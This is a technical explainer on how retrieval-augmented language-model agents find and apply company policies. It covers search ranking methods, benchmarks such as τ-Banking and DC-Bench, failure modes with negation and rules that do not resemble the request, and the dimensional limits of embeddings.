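# Retrieval-Augmented Systems and the Enforcement of Rules and Policies

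## How a rule reaches a language model through search

A large language model's output depends on its parameters, which are set in training, and its context, which is the text it receives with each request. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a step in which the system searches a collection of documents for each request and places a few passages in the context before the model answers or acts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the method as a way to supply facts. Companies now also use it to supply rules. Governing text is any text meant to bind what the system does, such as a company policy, a statute, a procedure or a standing instruction. The collection of governing text that the system searches is its rule store.

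Suppose a bank runs its support desk with an agent, a language model that can act on customer accounts through software functions called tools. A customer writes to ask for a higher credit limit. The customer disputed a card payment the week before, and the dispute is still pending. The bank's policy is to automatically reject any request for a higher limit while a dispute is pending. The customer doesn't know about this policy and mentions neither it nor the dispute. Will the agent raise the limit?

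The rule comes from τ-Banking, a simulated bank that Shi, Zytek and colleagues built to test support agents in *τ-Knowledge* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists a top score of 51.3% on it. In the original task, the customer asks for both the dispute and the increase in one conversation, and the agent has to notice that the order matters. The search is harder in the variant where the customer doesn't mention a dispute, because nothing in the message points towards that topic.

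### Four places for a rule

The bank could train the model on the rule, but training changes behaviour for every user at once, which suits broad principles better than one bank's lending conditions. In *Decision Context*, a study of how agents can retain their users' corrections, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) similarly set aside training on human feedback because it adjusts a model for a whole population and cannot follow individual users. The bank would also have to retrain the model whenever the policy changed, and nobody could trace a refusal to a specific sentence in the policy.

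A second option is the system prompt, the block of instructions that opens every conversation. Shi and colleagues keep a short set of rules there. One requires the agent to confirm two of four personal details (date of birth, email, phone number, address) before it opens a customer's records. If a customer asks for a human to handle a problem the agent could solve, another rule permits the transfer only after the fourth request. These rules are in the context whatever the customer writes, so the agent doesn't need to search for them.

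The third place is the rule store, where the rule is in one of hundreds of documents and reaches the model only if a search returns that document.

The last is program code outside the model. For example, in the bank setting of *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the software blocks a second credit to a checking account within 14 days of the first.

A rule can be in several of these places at once, and the consequences of a failed search depend on which. An agent that doesn't find the bank's policy against limit increases during a dispute will raise the limit if the policy exists only as a sentence in the rule store. If the bank's software also refuses those increases, the agent wastes some of the customer's time but can't raise the limit.

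### Why organisations search

The obvious reason to use search is the size of the document collection. τ-Banking has 698 documents with 194,562 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a real bank has far more. Some models can take in that much text at once, so Shi and colleagues tried putting the whole collection into the prompt. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, each completing about 12% of tasks. With search, GPT-5.2 completed 23% to 26%, depending on the search method, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 13% to 16%. These models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may handle long prompts better, but the result suggests that putting every rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use the right one.

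The bank pays for every token the model reads, so retrieving a few documents is also cheaper than supplying the whole collection. Ten documents of average length come to about 2,800 tokens, a seventieth of the collection.

Policies also change, and a company can add a new one to a rule store as a new file. *τ-knowledge*, Sierra's summary of the benchmark it developed, describes the knowledge bases of real companies as constantly evolving. *Retrieval*, OpenAI's guide to its commercial search service, describes how the service automatically splits and indexes each added file. The service also returns the source file with every result, so an agent can cite the policy it relied on and an auditor can check it.

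### From document to context

Before any customer writes, software cuts each document into chunks, the units that the search will later return. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens per chunk, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours. Every passage therefore appears in two chunks, except at the two ends of a file, and a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk is normally whole in the next. The τ-Banking documents average 279 tokens, so most of them would fit in a single chunk.

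An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. OpenAI's file search tool uses 256 numbers per chunk. The embeddings go into an index, which makes it quick to find the ones nearest to a given embedding. Microsoft's search service can compare a query's embedding with every stored one, or it can use a faster method, HNSW, which follows links between neighbouring embeddings and can miss a close match. A second index, for keyword search, records which chunks contain each word.

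When a request arrives, the system can search with the customer's message as it stands, a version rewritten by a model, or a query composed by the agent. Rewriting tends to help the search, but it can discard a condition. In one of OpenAI's examples, a question about safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials becomes "safety regulations for hazardous materials", which no longer distinguishes transport from storage.

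Next comes ranking, which works in two quite different ways. Dense retrieval, also called semantic search, embeds the query and compares it with each chunk by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

q and d are the embeddings of the query and the chunk. The numerator multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths, so only direction counts. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. OpenAI illustrates cosine similarity with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing shares no words with the query but has a cosine similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores only 28%, despite a 40% word overlap with the query by a simple measure.

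Lexical search ranks by shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, grew out of research on document retrieval in the 1970s and 1980s, as *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* recounts. For each query word t that occurs in a chunk d, the chunk earns

IDF(t) × f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + b × length / average length))

and its score is the sum over the query's words. IDF(t) is a weight that grows as the word becomes rarer in the collection, f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and k₁ and b are constants that engineers tune. Repetition helps, but each further occurrence adds less, and long chunks get a discount because they contain more words of every kind. In a bank's rule store "credit" appears nearly everywhere and counts for little. "Dispute" would count for more, had the customer written it.

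Many systems run both searches and merge the results. Adding the scores would be meaningless: OpenSearch's *Reciprocal rank fusion* gives the example of a BM25 score of 12.4 and a vector similarity of 0.87, which measure different things on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (c + rank(d))

The sum runs over the rankings, and c is a constant. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, fixed it at 60 after a pilot study in which anything from 10 to 100 did nearly as well. A large constant keeps a single search from dominating. With c = 0 a first place would be worth twice a second place, while with c = 60 it is worth under 2% more. (The original paper writes k for this constant, and Microsoft's *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)*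 warns readers not to confuse it with the k that sets how many neighbours a vector search returns.)

Here is how the formula might treat three chunks from the bank's store, with invented ranks, for the query "higher credit limit":

| Chunk | Rank by embedding | Rank by BM25 | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: how to request a higher limit | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| B: credit limits of each card | 2 | 9 | 1/62 + 1/69 = 0.0306 |
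| C: what a pending dispute blocks | 14 | 5 | 1/74 + 1/65 = 0.0289 |

Chunk C contains the rule that decides the case, but a purely dense search that returns ten results would leave it out. Fusion could bring C into the first ten, because it scores slightly higher than a chunk ranked tenth in both lists, which would score 0.0286. Whether it does depends on the scores of the other chunks in the store.

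That cutoff is called the top-k. The system keeps the k highest-ranked chunks and drops the rest. OpenAI's service returns ten results by default, and a developer can ask for up to fifty. Shi and colleagues also used k = 10, and found no statistically significant difference when they tried 5 and 20. But their agents could search without limit, and the researchers expect the search configuration to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches.

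Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate chunk and reorders the candidates. It can move chunk C from ninth place to first, but it can't recover a chunk that the earlier ranking never passed on. Shi and colleagues used a reranker that scored each document from 0 to 10 and discarded those below 5, but it did not significantly change the share of tasks completed.

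Finally, the software inserts the surviving chunks into the context, where the model reads them along with the conversation. The software may later remove them. When a conversation outgrew the model's limit, Shi and colleagues' system deleted the oldest quarter of the search results and left a note that the agent could repeat the search. This happened in only 1% to 3% of runs, all with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, but it means that a rule the agent found early can be missing from the context when the agent acts.

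### One search or many

In standard RAG, as Vahdat and Vaezipoor describe it, the system retrieves once, at the start. For the credit-limit request, it searches on the customer's own words before anyone has looked at the account or discovered the dispute. A single search with k = 10 also returns only ten documents, while a τ-Banking task requires 18.6 on average.

An agent can instead use search as one tool among several. It searches, reads, looks up the account, sees the pending dispute and searches again, this time with "dispute" in the query. Sierra reviewed thousands of transcripts and reports that the weakest agents search at the start and then work with whatever came back, while the strongest search again whenever the conversation brings in something new. Better results do not seem to come simply from searching more. GPT-5.5 ran 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2,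 and completed 12 percentage points more of the tasks. Stronger models also differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that better searching caused the better results.

Designers can also prescribe when to search. The instructions in *PolicyBank* (2026) require the agent to retrieve policy before it helps with any new request and whenever the user's intent changes. This may not help in the credit-limit case, because the customer's intent stays the same throughout and the dispute rule becomes relevant through a fact that turns up in the account.

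Vahdat and Vaezipoor built a system that fits this situation better. It searches again between tool calls, using a query that includes the results of all the calls so far, so a record of a pending dispute could bring up the rule about disputes. Across 71 test scenarios, their agent complied with the relevant corrections 95% of the time, against 55% with simple one-time retrieval. But the better system also rewrites corrections as short commands, among other differences, and the experiment does not separate the effects. Repeated search also helps only if the agent looks up the customer's disputes. If it checks only income and payment history, no later query will mention a dispute.

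### Finding, following and enforcing

Recall is the share of the needed passages that a search returned. Shi and colleagues measured it over a whole conversation. They marked the documents needed for each task, called gold documents, and counted how many entered the agent's context at least once. With the same embedding model, recall was 57% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the queries and 28% when GPT-5.2 wrote them with its reasoning switched off. Recall therefore depends on both the agent and the search engine, so a bank that changes its language model may change its recall even if the rule store stays the same.

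For rules, the failure that matters is a miss, in which a rule that applies is in the rule store but does not reach the model. A high average recall can hide a miss. An agent that retrieves 17 of 18 needed documents has a recall of 94%, even if the eighteenth contains the dispute rule.

Adherence means acting as a rule requires when the rule is in the context. It is a property of the model, and better search does not improve it. To study it apart from search, Shi and colleagues ran a version of their test that gave the agent the gold documents directly. If an agent raises the limit in this version, it does so with the dispute policy in its context, so the error is a failure of adherence.

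Enforcement makes a forbidden action impossible, or stops it, whatever the model decides. Designers of access-control software have long separated enforcement from deciding what a policy allows. *Which Rules Matter Now?* (Nguy, 2026) points out that in XACML, a standard for writing access policies, one component evaluates a request against the applicable policies and another carries out the decision. A system that only retrieves policies has nothing equivalent to the second component. The retrieved policy is more text in the model's input, so the limit still goes up if the model calls the tool that raises it.

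Keeping the three apart matters for testing. An agent may decline the increase because the customer's income is too low, without ever retrieving the dispute policy, and a test that checks only the outcome would record a success. A test that checks only the search would miss cases where the agent retrieves the right policy but doesn't follow it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor advise developers to evaluate both whether the search returned the right text and whether that text changed the agent's behaviour.

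### What ranking measures

Every ranking method described above scores how well a text matches a query, but a bank needs to know which rules apply to a case. Search works as well as it does because the rules that apply often resemble the query, as a policy on credit limits tends to resemble a question about credit limits. But whether a rule applies depends on facts, some of which may appear in neither the rule nor the query. The dispute policy, for instance, applies because of an entry in the bank's database.

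Searching by resemblance can also return text that is on topic but no longer applies. One τ-Banking task involves promotions for business accounts. For each type of account, the store holds one notice for a promotion that ended on 12 November and another for a promotion still running on 14 November, the date of the conversation. All of these notices resemble a query about current promotions, and only their dates distinguish the ones that apply.

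A reranker does not obviously close this gap, although it reads both texts in full. Shi and colleagues instructed theirs to treat a document as relevant if it helps to answer the query. A page on disputes does little to help someone who asks how to get a higher limit, so a reranker that correctly follows this definition could reasonably score the page low and remove the rule that decides the case.

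A top-k search also returns k chunks whether two rules apply or thirty. Nguy gives the example of an employee who proposes to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to an outside AI vendor. Rules on procurement, privacy, information security and AI governance may all apply, and perhaps rules on cross-border transfers and on deleting temporary copies. A search that puts the privacy policy first does well by the usual ranking standards, but the employee may still break the other rules.

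Nguy proposes dropping the fixed number. The system would average the embeddings of all the passages in each body of rules, compare a proposed action with each average, and send every body of rules above a set threshold to a reviewer. If none passed the threshold, the system would follow a fallback procedure and never treat the empty result as permission. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The method still scores by cosine similarity, and Nguy states that the equations give no evidence that closeness tracks whether a rule applies. Averaging also adds a risk, because a rare exception, such as a sentence about disputes in a long credit card policy, carries little weight in the mean and could be missed.

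## Rules that do not resemble the request they govern

A rule covers a class of cases, while a request describes one. The bank's dispute policy applies to any customer with a pending dispute, but the message comes from one customer who wants a higher credit limit. Applying the policy means substituting this customer for "any customer" and checking whether they have a pending dispute. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish rules from plain instructions in this way. They write a rule as σ ⊢ φ, where the premise σ and the conclusion φ both contain variables. For every substitution τ of actual things for the variables, if τ[σ] is true then so is τ[φ]. From the rule "if person A likes person B, then person B likes person A" and the fact that Mike likes Jane, it follows that Jane likes Mike.

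The rule that governs a request may share neither words nor topic with it. Search can miss such a rule because it ranks the rules before anyone has substituted the details of the request into them or checked whether their conditions are met. Even an embedding model that captured meaning perfectly would have this problem, regardless of any mathematical limits on embeddings.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) measures how well search retrieves abstract rules. Its benchmark, RuleWorld, contains 4.94 million rules, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". The rules are designed to defy common sense so that a model can't answer from what it learned in training. Each question is about particular entities, and the system must find the rules it needs in a shared pool. The table gives recall for rules written in ordinary English when the search returns exactly as many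 rules as the question needs.

| Method | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 54% | 36% | 22% |
| BM25 | 53% | 44% | 37% |
| Both, merged by rank | 51% | 38% | 30% |
| DynaRule | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Returning more results still misses many of the needed rules. Depending on the search method, the first ten results from a pool of 1,000 rules contained 45% to 49% of the needed rules, and the first hundred contained 59% to 76%.

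Abstract wording is only part of the explanation. A small model (7 billion parameters) with dense retrieval from 1,000 rules correctly answered 88% of questions that need a single rule. When the conclusion of one rule is the premise of the next, it correctly answered 2% of the two-step questions and none of the longer ones. A search on the question is unlikely to find the second rule, because that rule's premise appears only after the model has applied the first. The model itself accounts for some of the failures, since it correctly answered only 34% of the two-step questions even with a pool of 100 rules entirely in its prompt. Still, the results suggest that search works tolerably when rules are abstract but badly when the request lacks the facts needed to find them.

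DynaRule, in the last row, is Yu and colleagues' own system, and it does not use text search. It feeds an embedding of each rule directly into the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs which parts of the input matter for the next word. Training makes one layer of the model focus on the rules needed for a question. The model also learns to emit a special token whenever it needs new rules, and the system then replaces the old ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since DynaRule's recall is an average over reasoning steps and the other methods search only once. DynaRule also requires a large set of training questions labelled with the right rules, and access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents a commercial model has only if the vendor agrees.

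Rewriting the query is a lighter remedy. *Improve Rule Retrieval and Reasoning with Self-Induction and Relevance ReEstimate* (2025) has a language model guess a rule that would settle the question and adds it to the query, so that the search compares rule-like text with the actual rules. A second step rescores the results by checking whether each rule fits the facts of the case. For the credit-limit request, the model might guess "if a customer has unresolved problems on the account, decline the increase", which is fairly close to the real policy. But many company rules are too arbitrary to guess. For example, nothing in a customer's message would suggest that the bank allows one credit per checking account every 14 days.

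### Rules about form

The rule "Show the currency next to every amount" applies to almost every answer a financial agent writes but resembles none of the questions. In an example from Vahdat and Vaezipoor, a user has corrected the agent on this point and later asks about a company, Beta Inc. The stored correction is about formatting dollar amounts, so it is not particularly similar to a question about Beta.

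Their benchmark, DC-Bench, tests whether an agent applies such corrections to new cases. In each of its 71 scenarios, the agent first works on one company, Acme, and receives corrections. The researchers then ask about another company, Beta, to see whether the agent follows them. The scenarios cover a financial analyst's work and customer support. The tools return fixed outputs, and in the test phase only the retrieved text differs between the systems compared. GPT-4 grades each answer against a rubric of three to eight items. Code checks the requirements that a program can verify, and a failed check sets the score to zero. The main results are averages of five runs with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent.

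Plain retrieval had 89% compliance on the nine scenarios that test simple recall, several of which, judging by their names, concern form (a table, a two-sentence answer). This may not show that retrieval can find rules that don't resemble the request, because every scenario starts with an empty memory, and a search over a handful of chunks may return the formatting rule because there is little else to return. On the ten "persistence" scenarios, which include long conversations and large numbers of corrections, compliance fell to 21%. It was zero in the two scenarios built around 50 and 100 corrections. A company that tests retrieval on a small sample of its policies could easily miss this problem.

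Vahdat and Vaezipoor address this by routing rules by type. Their system, Forge Decision Context, labels each rule as format or content when it stores it. Format rules enter the context at the start of every task without a search, so only content rules depend on a search match. This seems clearly right for a short list of format rules, and it amounts to moving them from the rule store to the system prompt.

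Adding rules to a prompt can make models less accurate. Sun and colleagues gave models the one applicable rule along with two irrelevant ones, then thirty, and accuracy tended to fall as the number grew. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, but Yu and colleagues found a similar decline in GPT-5.1 when they enlarged the rule pool in its prompt from 100 to 1,000. Unneeded text can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. In one DC-Bench scenario, the agent complied every time without stored corrections but only 40% of the time with plain retrieval.

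Some rules about form are also conditional. "Show both currencies for customers who live abroad" is a formatting rule that depends on where the customer lives. If the system files it as universal, the agent has to check the condition on every request. The search has to be able to find the rule if the system files it as content instead.

### Rules that depend on facts found later

The dispute policy belongs here, since nobody has looked at the account when the customer's message arrives.

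Forge Decision Context handles such rules with triggers. A language model reads the record of a past session, turns each series of corrections into a short directive, and identifies the trigger, which is the point at which knowing the rule would have let the agent avoid the mistake. The system stores an embedding of the session up to that point. In later sessions, it embeds the session so far between tool calls and looks for similar triggers. Because the search compares situations, the rule's wording doesn't affect the match. In the credit-limit case, the trigger would be the point at which a customer had asked for a higher limit and the agent had just read that a dispute was pending.

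Vahdat and Vaezipoor built up to this system in stages, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Stage | All 71 scenarios | Conditional activation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Plain retrieval | 55% | 53% | 21% |
| Labels on the chunks that mark corrections | 63% | 76% | 37% |
| Linked records and a lookup at each tool call | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Lessons from the agent's own failed tool calls | 82% | 84% | 83% |
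| Directives with triggers, searched again between tool calls | 95% | 95% | 100% |

"Conditional activation" covers twelve scenarios in which a correction applies only under some condition, so it comes closest to the dispute policy. More than half of the rise from 53% to 95% came from labelling the chunks, when the system still searched only once. The last stage added 11 points, but it introduced directives, triggers, rules for resolving conflicts and a new way of searching together, so their separate effects are unknown. Persistence improved most when the researchers replaced the chunks with linked records and added a lookup at each tool call, and it is also unclear which of these two changes caused the improvement.

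Better search also can't account for the whole improvement. In a separate test on 54 scenarios, the researchers left the original conversation in the agent's context, so the agent could see every correction. It complied 69% of the time without the compiled rules and 90% with them. Some of those scenarios depend on lessons that no user had stated and that only the compiled rules contained. In others, the agent probably had the right text but didn't act on it until the system restated it as a command.

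The same team built the benchmark, the five systems, the scoring rubrics and the adapted versions of two rival methods, which is reason to expect somewhat lower scores elsewhere. However, the full system scored between 93% and 97% with each of five other models, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model. The more practical difficulty for a bank is obtaining triggers, which Forge Decision Context derives from recorded sessions in which the agent made a mistake and someone corrected it. A new policy document has no such sessions, so a person or a model would have to write its triggers in advance.

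Research on conversational memory gives some idea of how well systems can find rules that don't resemble the request. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) is a set of questions whose answers should reflect an earlier remark that the question doesn't resemble. *JustMem* (2026) reports that plain retrieval answered 63.8% of ordinary memory questions correctly but only 15.7% of the Locomo-Plus questions. Search failures can't explain the whole drop, because a model with the full conversation in its context also fell, from 57.2% to 21.7%. *T-Mem* (2026) describes a system that lost only 5.5 points between the two sets of questions. When it stores a memory, it also writes associative cues that link the memory to later situations that don't resemble it.

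Applied to policies, the same idea would attach the line "a customer asks for a higher credit limit" to the dispute policy. The first search would then find the policy before anyone had looked at the account. These results come from personal memories in chat and may not carry over to a bank's rule store. Even so, writing a few likely requests next to each policy takes little work and directly addresses the lack of resemblance. The weakness is that whoever writes the dispute policy has to anticipate credit limit requests and every other request that a dispute should block.

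Another option is to keep important constraints in the model's context throughout. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations in which a user mentions something early on, such as putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and later says something innocuous like "I've arrived". The assistant should then remind the user about the cello. In three of the five categories, the earlier and later remarks share no content words in more than 94% of cases. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 69% with retrieval and 73% with the full conversation in the basic version of the test, where conversations averaged 2,500 tokens. At 40,000 tokens, the scores fell to 39% with retrieval and 51% with the full conversation.

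In the short version, a memory system that kept key facts permanently in the prompt scored 75%, slightly better than the full conversation. But Zhang and colleagues also included cases in which the danger had passed and the assistant should say nothing. In those cases, the system was right only 55% of the time, compared with 77% for the full conversation. A support agent that made the same mistake would refuse credit increases because of disputes that the bank had already closed.

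Repeated searching gave mixed results when Yu and colleagues tested two established methods in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, for up to four rounds with 100 results each. With 10,000 rules in the pool, these methods reached a recall of 28% and 20%, compared with an average of about 22% for a single search with the same engine. The small model that wrote the queries may be partly responsible, and agents built on stronger models do seem to gain from searching again. But however many rounds there are, each query still has to resemble an abstract rule. Forge Decision Context changes both when the search happens and what text it compares, which may be why repeated search looks so much better there.

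The agent may never open the record that triggers a rule. To reduce this risk, a designer can have ordinary software load the account's open disputes, holds and warnings before the first search, so that the query can include them.

### Rules in words the user does not know

Suppose a customer writes, "A scammer got me to send him £900, can I have it back?" British banks call this an authorised push payment because the customer made the payment, despite being tricked into it. Different rules cover unauthorised transactions, such as a payment a thief makes with a stolen card, and the customer's message contains neither term.

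Lexical search does poorly here unless the rule happens to contain the word "scammer". Dense retrieval exists largely to handle such differences in wording, and it will probably return something about fraud, but it may return the wrong rule. Embedding models represent the two kinds of payment similarly, even though the difference may decide whether the customer bears the loss.

A language model can rewrite the message in the bank's vocabulary before the search, but the rewritten query commits the system to a legal classification that the agent hasn't yet checked. If the customer had written only "someone took £900 from my account", the model would have to guess between the two terms. It would be safer to search with the original message and with each plausible term, merge the results, and let the agent ask the customer what happened.

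*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and translates both rules and requests into a fixed vocabulary. Its rules tell an agent how to use software tools. For example, to answer a question about someone's maternal grandfather, the agent should find the mother first. A language model describes each rule using five fields, each with a closed list of values: domain, qualifier, action, strength and tool category. A model translates each request into the same kind of description. The system then removes rules for tools that aren't available and ranks the rest by how similar their fields are to the request's. The filter always keeps rules about how to break a question into steps, so this is also a form of routing by type.

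With Llama 3.2, a small model, matching on fields gave 31.1% correct answers on one set of tool-use tasks, compared with 29.4% for matching on the plain text of the rules. On a second set the figures were 56.6% and 54.1%. The gains are modest, and the first is not much larger than the reported standard deviation of 1.3 points. The figures measure completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the system found more of the right rules. The rule libraries were also small, with 67 and 121 rules after pruning. A larger library would give plain-text search more chances to fail, but it would also need a larger vocabulary and create more chances to misfile a rule.

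The main risk of any scheme with fixed fields is filing a rule under the wrong value. A hard filter then removes the rule completely, whereas an imprecise embedding still leaves it somewhere in the ranking, perhaps in twelfth place. For rules whose violation has serious consequences, it seems wiser to use the fields to raise the rank of matching rules than to exclude the others.

### Negation and exclusion

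The sentences "Customers with a pending dispute may not request a higher limit" and "customers without a pending dispute may request a higher limit" have the same topic and share nearly all their words. Rules often contain negations and exceptions like these, using phrases such as "unless", "except" and "does not apply to".

NevIR, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether search systems can distinguish two documents that differ only in a negation. Each item has two such documents and two queries, each of which fits one of the documents. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ordering gets each query right half the time and so passes 25% of items. A system that ignores the negation does worse, because it tends to rank the same document first for both queries and so gets one of them wrong.

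van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original tests and added newer models. Most embedding models scored between 7% and 23%, below chance, and the best, GritLM-7B, reached 39%. Rerankers scored between 25% and 65%. The highest scores came from large language models that received both documents and put them in order: GPT-4o reached 70% and o3-mini 77%. People score 100%. The gap between embedding models and rerankers makes sense, because an embedding model has to compress each document before it has seen the query, and one small word has little effect on the result.

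Two studies from October 2026 show that the problem persists. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit documents that support a claim so that they supported the opposite, then compared how each search method scored the two versions. When the edit was tiny, two current embedding models scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, so they barely distinguished it from its contradiction. BM25 scored the original higher in 84%.

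That is not a reason to use lexical search for negated rules. BM25 responds to any change of wording, and an edit may well remove a word that the query contains. Its scores don't indicate which version is true or which one applies. In van den Elsen and colleagues' tests, TF-IDF, an older method that also ranks by shared words, had the lowest score, passing 2% of items.

The other study, *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested NevIR's documents in a realistic search by ranking them among other candidates from a collection of about 2,000 passages. A hybrid search passed 10.8% of the items. Adding a reranker to reorder its first 20 results raised this to 43.4%, and using a 14-billion-parameter language model as the reranker raised it to 59.0%. The language model took about 6.5 hours on a single graphics card to process some 2,800 queries. It was also overconfident,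 giving both passages the top grade in about a fifth of the cases, although the instructions reserved that grade for passages that explicitly meet every condition in the query.

Bian and colleagues also recorded how the passages ranked, and their results suggest the failure is less serious for some systems. The hybrid search placed both the right passage and its negated version among the first ten results in 93% of cases, so an agent that reads ten results would usually receive both and could work out which one applies. The danger is greater when a system passes on only one or two passages, or when the exception is on a separate page that no search returned. In a store of many thousands of similar policies, one of the pair might also fall outside the first ten.

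Developers can retrain an embedding model on negated sentences. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), this raised one model's NevIR score from 8% to 41% but lowered its average score on general retrieval tasks from 43 to 36. That tradeoff looks poor for a rule store, because the search would distinguish "with" from "without" more often but find fewer of the relevant policies.

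Other remedies leave the embedding model alone and change the scoring. *NSFL* (2026) scores a document d against the negated query q₂ and against the same query without the negation, q₁, and combines the two:

S = 2 S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)

This is the ordinary score for q₂ plus the difference that the negation made, which doubles the negation's small effect on the score. The method raised pairwise accuracy on NevIR by 19% to 25%. The benchmark supplies both versions of each query, but in a live system a model would have to write the second one. The method also helps only when the query contains the negation, so it would not help when a customer asks for a higher limit and the "unless" is in the policy.

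Exclusions in the query are a separate problem. In *ExcluIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,452 queries that rule something out, such as a request for science-fiction films of 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. Each query has one right document and one wrong one, so chance is 50%. BM25 scored 53%, and the embedding models ranged from 54% to 68% depending on their design and training data. Training on one kind of negation seldom helps with the other. Of the four types of model that van den Elsen and colleagues trained on NevIR, only the conventional reranker also improved on exclusions.

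*E-SENS* (2026) proposes splitting such a query into its wanted and unwanted parts and lowering the score of documents that match the unwanted part. The method needs no change to the stored embeddings, so it also works with commercial embedding services. This is sensible for a film search, but in a rule store it could make the search miss a rule that applies. Suppose the bank's customer writes, "This isn't about my dispute, I just want a higher limit." A system that applies the exclusion would lower the score of every document about disputes, including the policy that forbids the increase. The customer can choose what to discuss but not which rules apply, so a search for governing text should keep the excluded topic in the query.

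## What embeddings and search indexes can and cannot return

Dense retrieval is also limited by the number of dimensions in its embeddings, regardless of how rules are worded. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if embeddings have too few dimensions, some sets of documents can never be the top results for any query. Several papers from 2026 examine how much this matters in practice, and they mostly conclude that current embeddings are large enough but that models use them poorly.

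### How many dimensions a store needs

The dimension d of an embedding is how many numbers it contains. Weller and colleagues take a store of n documents and require that, for every set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set. There are C(n, k) such sets, the number of ways to choose k things out of n. They also require a margin γ, which means that every document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Scores are cosine similarities, so they run from −1 to 1. Under these requirements,

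d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

All embeddings have length 1. The proof shows that queries for different sets must be some distance apart, and that only a limited number of such queries fit into d dimensions.

1. Take two different sets of k documents, S and T, and the queries u and w that retrieve them. S contains some document a that T lacks, and T contains some document b that S lacks.
2. With query u, a scores at least 2γ above b, so u · (a − b) ≥ 2γ. With query w it is the other way round, so w · (b − a) ≥ 2γ. Adding the two gives (u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ.
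3. Since a and b have length 1, a − b has length at most 2. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so u − w has length at least 2γ. Any two queries are therefore at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around each of the C(n, k) queries. The balls don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
5. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so C(n, k) × γᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

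For τ-Banking, n is 698 and k is about 19, the number of documents an average task needs. There are roughly 7 × 10³⁶ sets of 19 documents, and the natural logarithm of that number is 84.8. Weller and colleagues regard γ = 0.1 as roughly typical of current models, which makes the denominator log 11, or 2.40. The embeddings therefore need at least 36 dimensions. OpenAI's file search uses 256, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. Even with a million documents, the bound for sets of 19 would be only 94.

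The bound grows slowly with the size of the store and almost in proportion to k. Weller and colleagues give these values for γ = 0.1:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6 | 23 | 135 | (only one set) |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

So the bound could matter for a request like "list every policy that mentions a fee", which might have hundreds of right answers, but it shouldn't matter for a request that needs 19 documents.

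### What the margin adds

A lower bound doesn't show that 36 dimensions would be enough, and the number needed depends heavily on the margin. Suppose the bank places its 698 documents evenly around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A query that points straight at a document ranks it first, so every document can be retrieved on its own. This works for any number of documents, but with 698 the runner-up scores only 0.00004 less, so a tiny error could change which document ranks first.

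*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses an older theorem to show that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to rank any k documents first, however large the store. *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves nearly the same bound for several scoring methods. For sets of 19 documents, 39 dimensions are enough, and a converse theorem implies that at least 38 are needed, even with no margin. At this size, the packing argument therefore gives a slightly weaker bound than the one already known.

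The gap is again the problem with the 2k + 1 construction. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated a gap that the construction is guaranteed to achieve. For the bank's store, that guaranteed gap is about 10⁻¹²⁰, far below the precision of the numbers computers use to store embeddings.

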